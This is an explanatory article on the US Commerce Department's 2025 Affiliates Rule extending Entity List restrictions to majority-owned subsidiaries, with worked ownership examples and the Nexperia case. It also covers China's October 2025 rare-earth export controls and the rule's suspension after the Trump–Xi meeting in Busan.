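# The 2025 BIS Affiliates Rule (the 50% rule) and its suspension after the Trump–Xi meeting in Busan

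## Why subsidiaries of blacklisted companies escaped US export controls

The Affiliates Rule, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025, extends the export restrictions on blacklisted companies to every foreign company at least half owned by such companies. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, exporters are back under an older test, which leaves a separately incorporated subsidiary free of its parent's restrictions unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too.

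### How the blacklist works

BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Much of the EAR restricts what can be sent where, so some chips, machine tools and software need a licence to go to some countries, whoever is buying. The Entity List adds restrictions on named foreign parties. A supplier may need a licence to send a listed party goods that other customers in the same country could order freely. The requirement also covers re-exporting the goods from a third country and transferring them within a foreign country.

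BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the published text of the Affiliates Rule, dates the Entity List to February 1997, when the concern was nuclear proliferation. The grounds for listing are now much wider. The government needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, Defense, Energy and State are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. A majority can add a party, but removing one or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. Kharon, which sells ownership data to compliance departments, counted 3,396 parties on the list before the Affiliates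 Rule appeared. BIS also keeps a Military End-User (MEU) List, which requires licences for a narrower set of items.

Each entry on the Entity List states which items need a licence and how officials will treat an application. The most common policy, according to BIS, is a "presumption of denial", which means officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them to approve. Exporters can always apply, as BIS noted when it announced the Affiliates Rule in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in a December 2023 review that BIS was approving technology transfers to companies on its own blacklist, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). He wanted a presumption of denial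 to mean refusal in essentially every case.

US export controls would not ordinarily cover a server chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a buyer in China. But under the foreign direct product rules, certain foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR if the maker used US technology or equipment and the goods are destined for companies that BIS has marked with a footnote on the Entity List. Chinese supercomputer and AI developers, for instance, have received "footnote 4". Such a footnote can matter more to a computer maker than the listing itself, because it cuts off foreign suppliers as well as American ones.

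### Branches and subsidiaries

Before the Affiliates Rule, restrictions covered the listed company and anything that was not "legally distinct" from it. This included branch offices, even those trading under another name, because a branch is the same legal person as the company. The restrictions did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones, or parent and sister companies, because each is a different legal person.

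Under the old standard, a company's listing did not automatically cover even its branches in other countries. BIS gave the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover that office unless BIS had named it separately or there was information that the goods were really for the Chinese company.

Applying the Entity List only to the companies it named had advantages. An exporter could find out whether the list applied to a customer by looking up the customer's name in the government's Consolidated Screening List. The End-User Review Committee had also considered every separately incorporated company under restriction.

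An unlisted subsidiary escaped only the additional licence requirement that attached to its parent by name. The item-based rules still applied to it, and so did other end-use and end-user restrictions. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that those restrictions apply whether or not a company is on the list. Suppliers also could not knowingly use a subsidiary to get around its parent's listing. Kharon quotes BIS guidance that a company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed company, in a deal the listed company could not lawfully make, would probably be involved in a violation.

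That arrangement depended heavily on what the exporter knew or bothered to find out, and by 2025 BIS had decided this was not good enough. BIS says listed firms could create new companies and use them to deceive suppliers into shipping goods that the parent could not get. The agency says it frequently had to identify such companies and publish new rules to list them, but nothing stopped the parent from creating more.

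### Inspur, Sugon and Geovis

The Commerce Department added Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud-computing and data company, to the Entity List on 2 March 2023, but did not add its subsidiaries. Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her to list them too, since American firms could otherwise avoid the restrictions by shipping to the subsidiaries.

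BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries on 25 March 2025, more than two years after it listed the parent. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that they were added for helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items. All six received a footnote 4 designation. The entry for one of them, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, includes eight aliases and a long paragraph of addresses, which illustrates how difficult it can be for exporters to check names.

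BIS's notice doesn't give a figure for how much American hardware reached these companies in the interval. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, expected the new listings to reduce the revenue of big US chip firms, which implies that those firms had been earning revenue from these companies. Inspur doesn't quite fit the account of newly created shells, because Inspur Electronic Information was an established server maker. The 2023 listing had named the Inspur group but left out a business that bought components. BIS calls the six companies subsidiaries but gives no ownership percentages, so its notice doesn't show how many of them an automatic 50 percent test would have covered.

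The same notice added four companies connected with Sugon, a maker of high-performance servers that BIS had listed in 2019. Sinocism describes one of them, Suma, as a Sugon subsidiary and another, Nettrix, as in effect a cutout. BIS instead cited the four companies' work on Chinese exascale supercomputers and the significant manufacturing capacity they had supplied to Sugon. An ownership test does not cover a company that helps a listed firm without belonging to it, so the committee would still have to find and list that company individually.

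Geovis Technology is a clearer example. BIS listed it in 2024 over its connections to companies supporting China's high-altitude balloon programme. *What a BIS 50% Rule Would Mean for Compliance* (Bacic, 2025), written for Kharon, reported that Geovis Technology owns 65 percent of an unlisted company, Geovis Environment Technology. That subsidiary had sold services to its parent and data systems to the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. This does not prove that American goods passed between them, and Kharon sells the kind of screening that an ownership rule makes necessary. Still, the Entity List did not restrict the subsidiary, even though its majority owner and a military customer were both listed.

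Sometimes the unlisted company is a subsidiary of a subsidiary. In 2025, BIS listed the engineering-software firm Shanghai Suochen and one direct subsidiary. Kharon then identified several unlisted second-tier subsidiaries that had dealt with key military customers for years.

Parent companies could also escape the controls. AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* mentions the AI company SenseTime, which sidestepped restrictions that named only one of its subsidiaries. A rule that extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns would not cover the listed company's parent.

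### Who wanted an ownership test

In a December 2023 review, House committee chairman McCaul objected to BIS's habit of designating one affiliate at a time, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. He preferred that each designation cover the listed company's entire corporate network. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, he wanted the agency to at least adopt the 50 percent rule used in sanctions.

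Five days after McCaul's review, the House Select Committee on China released a bipartisan strategy with nearly 150 recommendations (Mayer Brown, *US House Committee Proposes Reset to US*, 2023). One was to extend licence requirements to the subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In July 2025 Representative Keith Self introduced the STOP Shells Act, which would have required the Commerce Secretary to apply a 50 percent test to both the Entity List and the MEU List (US House of Representatives, 2025).

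The idea also had support inside the executive branch. Landon Heid, Trump's nominee to run export administration at BIS, raised it at a Senate confirmation hearing. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, said in May 2025 that officials had been debating it internally for some time. He said the enforcement side found the lack of such a rule frustrating because a listed company could so easily set up another subsidiary.

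Axelrod also saw a difficulty with an ownership test. If the Defense Department relies on one part of a foreign group, the committee can list a different part under the old standard and leave that one alone. Under an ownership test, listing the parent also restricts everything below it, so departments may resist the listing altogether. Bacic notes that BIS could end up adding fewer companies to the list.

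### The Treasury's older rule

All these proposals followed the model of the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US financial sanctions. Its main blacklist is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. If blocked persons individually or together own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or through other companies, the Treasury generally treats that company as blocked too, even if it isn't on any list. BIS borrowed that threshold partly because exporters should already be checking it to comply with sanctions.

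But blocking a company is different from requiring a licence to supply it. When the Treasury blocks a company, US persons anywhere in the world may not deal with it without authorisation or an exemption. Any property it has in the United States, or that US persons hold elsewhere, is frozen, and the holder must report it. The Entity List restricts a company's access to items subject to the EAR. It does not freeze the company's property or stop it from holding a dollar bank account or selling its products to Americans.

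Export controls reach further than sanctions in one respect, because they still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Sanctions mainly bind US persons and dealings that touch US territory. Under export controls, a foreign distributor reselling American equipment to a listed company in a third country needs a licence from BIS.

The Treasury and BIS also look at ownership for different reasons. The Treasury asks whether a blocked person has an interest in property, and a majority stake in a company plainly is one. BIS says it is concerned about diversion, the chance that an affiliate will pass goods to its listed owner. For BIS, half-ownership is therefore a rough proxy for risk, since a subsidiary may never have passed anything to its owner.

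Until September 2025, the Commerce and Treasury departments applied different ownership standards even to some of the same sanctioned parties. In March 2024, BIS added licence requirements for parties under certain Treasury sanctions programmes. When exporters asked which ownership test applied, BIS said it used the "legally distinct" standard, so the Treasury could treat a subsidiary as blocked even though the matching BIS requirement did not apply to it.

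### Rare earths and the trade talks

Bacic cited a Bloomberg report that the new rule could appear as soon as June 2025, but it appeared at the end of September, during a trade negotiation in which China had shown that it had export controls of its own.

Rare earths are seventeen metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Most are not especially scarce, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and polluting. China does about 90% of the world's refining. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and certain magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong at high temperatures. Like an Entity List restriction, this was a licence requirement rather than a ban, but China issued licences so slowly that some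 carmakers halted production because they lacked parts.

Tariffs had meanwhile climbed above 100 percent on both sides. Negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to cut them for 90 days, discussed rare-earth licences again in London in June, and met in Stockholm in July. In August the two governments extended the tariff truce to 10 November.

By then one American export control had already become part of the bargaining. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China in April, then let them resume in July. The Hill reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a broader rare-earth deal and played down the chip as Nvidia's "fourth best". John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the Select Committee, called the resumption a serious threat to US technological leadership, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could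 weaken US leadership* (2025).

Negotiators met again in Madrid in mid-September. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on September 19 and planned to meet in South Korea the following month. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule ten days after the call. China responded in October with what Moolenaar, in a statement from the House Select Committee on China, later called "a massive expansion of its export controls".

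## How the 50 percent ownership test works

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter adds up the stakes that listed entities hold in a foreign company, directly or through other companies. If the total is 50 percent or more, the company is restricted too, and exporters must apply the same test to any company in which it holds a stake.

If suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, they also need one to send it to that company's affiliate, and officials review the application under the same policy. The rule covers affiliates in every foreign country, not only the one where the owner is listed. BIS put the rule into force on 29 September 2025 without first consulting the public, but goods already in transit had until 29 October to arrive.

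### Which owners count

BIS applied the test to owners on the Entity List, owners on the MEU List, and people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions programmes, adding together stakes from all three groups. The law firm Davis Polk, in *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by an Entity List firm and 20 percent by an MEU List firm, which the rule covers. The Treasury's own test is narrower here because it does not add a blocked person's stake to that of someone under lighter sanctions.

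BIS left the Unverified List out of the rule. That list names companies that received US goods BIS could not check on for reasons outside the US government's control, and BIS reasoned that a subsidiary may never have received such goods. BIS also left out people under denial orders, because a separate procedure already lets it extend those orders to related parties, who get notice and a chance to respond. The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it does not cover a listed Chinese firm's subsidiary in Texas.

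The Entity List includes a few addresses without company names, where company-registration agents or freight firms have handled a lot of diverted goods. Restrictions on a company at such an address do not extend to its subsidiaries unless BIS has also listed the company by name. The rule also does not cover subsidiaries of military end users that BIS has not listed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, hospitals get no exemption, so suppliers to a hospital that belongs to a listed military organisation would face restrictions even if the hospital only treated patients.

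The rule also extended restrictions to a listed company's own branches abroad, such as the Malaysian sales office that the old standard did not cover. ArentFox Schiff found this change in BIS's explanatory table and FAQs but could not find it in the regulations themselves.

### Working through the ownership sums

BIS illustrated the test with hypothetical companies. Company A is on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Company B is also listed, but its suppliers need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods, and officials decide case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C.

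C is subject to A's terms because they are stricter than B's. This would be true even if A held 15 percent and B held 35 percent. A small listed shareholder can therefore determine how the US government treats the whole company, as long as it and other listed owners together hold at least half.

Company C owns 50 percent of Company D. Because C is already a restricted company, its stake counts in full and the rule covers D as well, even though A and B have only a 25 percent interest in D when the stakes are multiplied. Davis Polk compares this to a light switch, using a term from Treasury guidance.

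The rule does not apply when listed ownership is below 50 percent. Suppose a listed firm owns 49 percent of a holding company, and no other listed entity has a stake. The rule does not cover the holding company or its subsidiaries, even those the holding company owns completely.

Davis Polk gives a more extreme case, in which the holding company owns 60 percent of a factory and the listed firm owns the other 40 percent directly. The listed firm's total interest in the factory is about 69 percent, but the Treasury would not treat the factory as blocked, because only the direct 40 percent counts. BIS's FAQs do not include this example, but Davis Polk infers that BIS would reach the same result, since BIS says it is adopting the Treasury's test. The rule's wording supports this, because it counts the stakes of listed entities and of companies already restricted through ownership, and the holding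 company is neither. BIS's guidelines on applying the rule, Supplement No. 8 to Part 744 of the EAR, only advise caution where a listed entity has a significant stake below half, and do not work through such a case.

A listed firm's 25 percent interest in a company can therefore be enough to trigger the rule, while a 69 percent interest can fall short. This is strange if the aim is to measure how much the listed firm stands to gain from the company. But the method makes the calculation easier, since an exporter can work up the ownership chart one layer at a time. It also gives listed firms an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to reduce their stake to 49 percent. BIS noted that the End-User Review Committee can still list such a company by name, and it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

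The foreign direct product rules differ slightly because the owners' restrictions accumulate. In BIS's example, a company has one listed owner with a footnote 3 designation, which covers Russian and Belarusian military buyers, and another with a footnote 1 designation. Foreign suppliers to that company have to check their goods against the criteria for both footnotes. A footnote's restrictions can apply even if the owner with that designation holds less than half of the company, as long as the listed owners together hold at least 50 percent, according to Nixon Peabody's *BIS issues Affiliates Rule* (2025).

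### What exporters have to find out

The test is based on ownership, not control, as BIS's FAQs make explicit, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). If a listed company ran another firm through contracts or a friendly board but owned less than half of it, the rule would not cover that firm. But BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, a warning sign that obliges the exporter to look harder before shipping. The older ban on knowingly supplying a listed company through a front also applies regardless of ownership.

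Exporters face strict liability. A supplier that ships to a company covered by the rule without a licence has broken the rule even if it did not know who owned the company, because the supplier's knowledge affects only the penalty.

BIS added Red Flag 29 to its guidance for cases where an exporter knows that a listed entity owns part of a customer but can't determine how much. The exporter has to work out the percentage, find a licence exception that applies, or ask BIS for a licence. The application must name the listed owners, describe the search and explain why it failed. If BIS then finds that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary. ArentFox Schiff asked what happens if BIS can't determine the percentage either, and how much checking BIS expects when nothing suggests a listed owner.

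An affiliate that thinks it poses no risk can ask to be excluded from its owner's entry. The committee can exclude one affiliate or all of a listed entity's affiliates if it finds no significant risk that they will pass goods to the owner. Excluding an affiliate requires a unanimous vote because it modifies the entry, even though the restrictions first applied to the affiliate without a vote.

BIS eased the rule's introduction with a temporary general licence, which let exporters ship without applying case by case. It covered shipments to allied and partner countries, broadly NATO members and others with close defence ties to the United States. It also covered shipments to joint ventures in other countries, except Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, if the listed owner's partner was an unrestricted company from the United States or one of those allied or partner countries.

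BIS gave the temporary licence's expiry date as 28 November 2025 in the preamble and 1 December in the regulatory text. Davis Polk presumed that the regulatory text would prevail. The discrepancy had no effect because BIS suspended the whole rule on 10 November. But if the suspension lapses in January 2027, the temporary licence will return more than a year after its expiry date, and BIS would have to issue a new one to give anybody a grace period.

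### How many companies, and at what cost

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year and 35 requests for exclusion. These numbers are very low, since Kharon counted 3,396 parties on the Entity List, about 14 for each expected new application, and a large company on the list can have dozens of subsidiaries.

The estimate measures paperwork, not how many companies the rule covers. A supplier that expects a refusal will often drop the customer without applying for a licence. BIS's figures for the work involved have the same limitation. It allows about half an hour for a licence application and 15 hours for an exclusion request, or around 650 hours a year for all exporters combined. That total excludes time spent tracing the owners of customers the rule turns out not to cover, which would be most of the work.

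BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer name every restricted company. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expected that many more companies would have to pay for screening tools with ownership data, which mostly larger international companies had used before. It added that no such tool has complete data, and that penalising an exporter whose tool had shown nothing wrong would raise real questions about whether full compliance was feasible.

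BIS's main answer, that exporters should already be doing this research for Treasury sanctions, is reasonable for a multinational with a sanctions department. It is weaker for a small manufacturer, and weaker still when the research concerns Chinese companies, because many firms on the Entity List are not under Treasury sanctions and exporters had less reason to find out what those firms own. BIS also suggested that exporters could use commercial screening services, and said it might publish guidance on particular affiliates or add them to the list by name. Naming affiliates would help exporters most, but BIS wanted to avoid having to do that work by adopting the rule.

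The US government shut down days after the rule appeared, and Davis Polk noted that this halted most of BIS's licensing and guidance. Exporters who could not establish a customer's ownership therefore had to apply for a licence when BIS was barely processing any.

The public submitted 29 comments on the rule. In November 2026, BIS said it would consider them in future rulemakings, so its existing replies to industry all predate industry's formal objections.

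### Chips and chipmaking equipment

The rule changed little for the most advanced AI chips. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country. Sales to a Chinese AI developer's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, already required a licence under the legally distinct standard.

The rule made more difference to less powerful hardware than to advanced chips. Chip controls depend on performance, so a processor below the limits can go to most Chinese buyers without a licence. An Entity List entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods. If a company has such an entry, the Affiliates Rule would require a licence to send its majority-owned subsidiaries weaker processors, network equipment, spare parts and software.

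The same applies to chipmaking equipment. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced tools to Chinese factories, but a plant that makes older kinds of chips can buy a good deal of equipment without a licence if BIS's lists and end-use rules don't cover the plant. If a listed chipmaker owned such a plant through a separate company, the Affiliates Rule would require the plant's suppliers to get the licences that the chipmaker's entry requires, including for replacement parts.

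The rule would also affect foreign suppliers. If the listed owner is an AI developer with a footnote 4 designation, they would need a US licence to send certain foreign-made chips and computers to its subsidiaries. Footnote 5 imposes the same requirement on some foreign-made chipmaking equipment. This could cut off a subsidiary outside China from third-country supplies that had never passed through the United States.

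The ownership test does not cover renting. A Chinese company can use chips in a data centre that someone else owns without making the owner its affiliate. BIS addressed this in a separate rule, issued on 16 November 2026 while the Affiliates Rule was suspended. That rule covers advanced chips and remote access to computing power at some foreign data centres, and the law firm Wiley describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

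### Nexperia

Nexperia is the best example of how far the ownership test can reach. The company is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and grew out of the electronics company Philips. Carmakers use large numbers of its products, which are simple components such as transistors rather than AI chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 but did not list Nexperia.

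Under the old standard, Nexperia remained free to buy American goods. The Affiliates Rule covered it from the first day because Wingtech owned all of it, and the rule also covered Nexperia's majority-owned subsidiaries. The temporary licence let the Dutch headquarters keep buying for about two months. It did not cover Nexperia's factories in China, because China is not among the allied countries and the factories were not joint ventures with an allied partner.

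At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law for protecting essential supplies, citing concerns about how Nexperia was run and risks to Europe's supply. The American rule was also a consideration. According to court papers from October 2025, US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption. In October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang and put nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration.

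China reacted in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from its assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese unit told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Carmakers around the world ran short of chips. They had found workarounds by March 2026, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), which attributes the shortage to the breakdown in Dutch-Chinese relations.

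The Affiliates Rule was only one cause of the dispute over Nexperia. The Dutch were also worried about Zhang's management, and in February 2026 the court found enough reason for doubt to order a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists the handling of a conflict of interest among the court's concerns. But the rule had given a US ally a reason to care who ran a company on its territory, and China's response hurt carmakers that had no part in the dispute.

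The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in place and Nexperia split. Its Chinese unit looked for new sources of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and restarted the Dongguan plant. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025. Its revenue for the year held steady at $2.04 billion, but it booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

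In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its management in a Dongguan court, asking for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. Nexperia then sued for $2 billion in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units had built a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese case, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China.

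Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company could still reunite with its China operations (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

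The size of that stake could decide whether the Affiliates Rule applies to Nexperia. Wingtech has lost its votes, but the rule is based on ownership, so Nexperia would probably fall under it again if the suspension ended. This is not certain, because the court has transferred the shares to an administrator and the rule has no provision for shares held that way. If investors bought more than half, Wingtech would drop below the threshold and the rule would no longer cover Nexperia, though its remaining Chinese shareholder would be a red flag. If they bought only a minority stake, Nexperia would still need an exclusion from Washington.

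## China's response and the exchange at Busan

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published six export control notices (Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62). They required licences for more metals, for the equipment and know-how used to refine them, and for certain goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. After the Busan meeting, China suspended the notices for a year, before most of the requirements had taken effect.

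### The six notices

MOFCOM's Notice No. 57 (2025) added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven metals that had needed licences since April, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths. It also covers products containing them, including materials for optical fibre. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets, stayed off the list, but exporters already needed a licence for neodymium magnets that also contained dysprosium or terbium.

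MOFCOM's Notice No. 56 (2025) covers ores, separation chemicals and 26 categories of processing equipment, from extraction centrifuges to the furnaces that sinter magnets. This is a problem for countries that want their own refineries. Jacob Gunter of MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, said controls on processing equipment denied newcomers the cheapest and most advanced machinery.

Notice No. 62 requires exporters to get a licence for technology used in rare-earth mining, separation, magnet-making and recycling, and for services such as assembling or repairing a production line, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Chinese citizens also need permission before giving substantial help to rare-earth operations abroad, so an Australian refinery could not hire engineers from China for such work unless they had permission.

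MOFCOM's notices also covered goods other than rare earths. No. 55 covered superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and No. 58 covered certain lithium batteries and graphite materials for their anodes. Notices 55 to 58 were due to take effect on 8 November, while No. 62 took effect immediately.

### Goods made outside China

Notice No. 61 was the most ambitious because it claimed authority over sales between two foreign countries. China had given itself this authority a year earlier, but MOFCOM had not made clear how it would use the power, according to the law firm Jones Day in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025).

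Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a Japanese company selling magnets to a German customer, for example, would need a Chinese licence if Chinese dysprosium made up at least 0.1 percent of the magnets' value. The same threshold applies to components that contain such magnets and to sputtering targets, the pieces of metal that chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

A foreign magnet containing no Chinese metal could also need a Chinese licence if its maker had used Chinese technology to refine the metal or make the magnet. This clause is unclear in the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but MOFCOM's Chinese text clearly requires the technology to come from China. Both requirements were due to start on 1 December 2025. Only the clause on reselling Chinese-made metals, magnets and targets from one foreign country to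 another applied immediately.

MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its own blacklists, including subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more. It would decide case by case on items for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on items for the equipment and materials used to make those chips. Items for research on AI with potential military uses would get the same review. Humanitarian shipments needed no licence, but the exporter had to report them within ten working days.

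US officials thought the notice covered much more than magnets. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said a South Korean company selling a phone in Australia would need China's approval, because the phone's chips might contain Chinese materials. Geopolitechs' *Expert Suggests China Could Differentiate the U.S. From Other Countries* quotes both Greer and MOFCOM, which replied that the controls on foreign-made goods were strictly limited to magnets, related components and sputtering targets.

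The notice gives some support to both readings. Its item list does not include phones, but the notice also includes a declaration for suppliers to pass on to their customers. Under that declaration, the controls extend to other products made from the listed items if controlled Chinese metals account for more than 0.1 percent of the product's value. For an $800 phone, the threshold would be 80 cents' worth, which is probably more than a phone contains. An electric motor with many dysprosium magnets would exceed the threshold much more easily.

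China would also have had trouble enforcing the notice. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, doubted that Taiwan would welcome Chinese inspectors at the chipmaker TSMC. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, pointed out in the same discussion that many chip companies had stockpiled rare earths, so the controls might affect them more slowly than China hoped. He was more worried about carmakers and other manufacturers that need magnets.

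### Comparison with the US rules

Much of Notice No. 61 follows American regulations closely, and so does the restriction on Chinese citizens in No. 62.

| Feature | US rules | China's October notices |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Threshold usually 25 percent of value, but zero for some items | 0.1 percent of value, for listed magnets, components and sputtering targets |
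| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Foreign direct product rules | A similar rule for Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | 50 percent, adding together the stakes of several listed owners | 50 percent, with no instructions on adding stakes together |
| Advanced chip production | Limits at about 14–16 nanometres for logic and 128 layers for flash memory; licences usually refused for Chinese-owned factories | 14 nanometres and 256 layers; decisions case by case |
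| Help from citizens | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | Chinese citizens need a licence to support rare-earth operations abroad |
| Treatment of countries | Requirements vary by country group | Same requirements for all, with differences left to licensing |

The ownership thresholds in the US and Chinese tests match, and the law firm Freshfields calls the tests functionally identical in *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies*. But the Chinese test would have affected far fewer transactions, because it applied only to the items in Notice No. 61 and to much shorter lists of companies. One of these lists, the Watch List, was still empty when Freshfields wrote.

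The lack of country groups helps explain why the notices alarmed so many governments. US allies know they will face the lightest American rules, but under China's notices a European or Japanese company could only apply to MOFCOM and wait. A Chinese trade expert quoted by Geopolitechs replied that China could easily adopt country groups too, and that the United States might then end up in the strictest one.

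### Was it retaliation?

MOFCOM first explained the rare-earth notices without mentioning the United States. In remarks carried by CLS Fintech (2025) on 9 October, the ministry's spokesperson said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, and that some had acquired refining technology illegally.

Three days later, MOFCOM complained that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, including the Affiliates Rule, which it said affected thousands of Chinese companies. In the same statement, MOFCOM called China's new port fees on American ships "countermeasures". It did not formally describe the rare-earth controls as retaliation, but called them a normal step in refining China's own system.

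American officials argued that China had planned the controls earlier and was using the Affiliates Rule and other US measures as an excuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had clearly intended to act "all along" (Lawder and Shalal, Reuters) and accused Beijing of trying to "backfill" the narrative (The Washington Times, 2025). As evidence, he cited an August threat by China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the United States went ahead with its port fees on Chinese ships.

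If Bessent's account is right, China was considering something drastic at least a month before the Affiliates Rule appeared. But Li's threat depended on the port fees, which suggests that China had planned retaliation in advance rather than a move unrelated to American actions.

The notices also show signs of long preparation. The legal basis for No. 61 dates from October 2024, and No. 56 specifies kiln dimensions, furnace temperature ranges and electrolysis current densities that officials are unlikely to have worked out in ten days. But they could easily have added the ownership test at the last minute, since it takes up only part of one sentence and uses the threshold that BIS had just adopted. Freshfields calls the test a direct response to the Affiliates Rule.

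Outside analysts differ mainly in emphasis. Risse (2025), in *A Widening Net*, for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, describes the controls as the latest step in a multi-year strategy. Oxford Economics (2025), in *China flexes its rare earths dominance, again*, considers them a likely response to the expansion of US controls and says the timing suggests tactics ahead of the Trump–Xi meeting. Miller also thought China was clearly preparing for negotiations. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, see the controls as both a targeted response to the United States and an effort to complete China's own system.

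"Retaliation" describes the timing and ownership test of China's controls fairly well. It describes the rest of the package less well, because China had been building these controls for years and would probably have introduced many of them anyway.

### From the tariff threat to the stay

On 10 October, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software. Neither side's threatened measures were due to take full effect for weeks, which left time to negotiate. Greer said on 15 October that he expected China to drop its plan and both countries to return to where they had been a week earlier. The same day, Bessent suggested that the United States could extend the tariff truce for longer than the usual three months if China delayed its plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025).

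The United States conceded more than Greer had suggested, because it suspended an Affiliates Rule that had been in force a week earlier. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Agrees to Delay Implementation of BIS Affiliates Rule*, Bessent announced the suspension on Fox News that day. He later told the Financial Times that "we have reached an equilibrium" that could hold for the next 12 months. He also thought that the global reaction had slightly alarmed China's leaders and that their power over critical minerals would soon fade.

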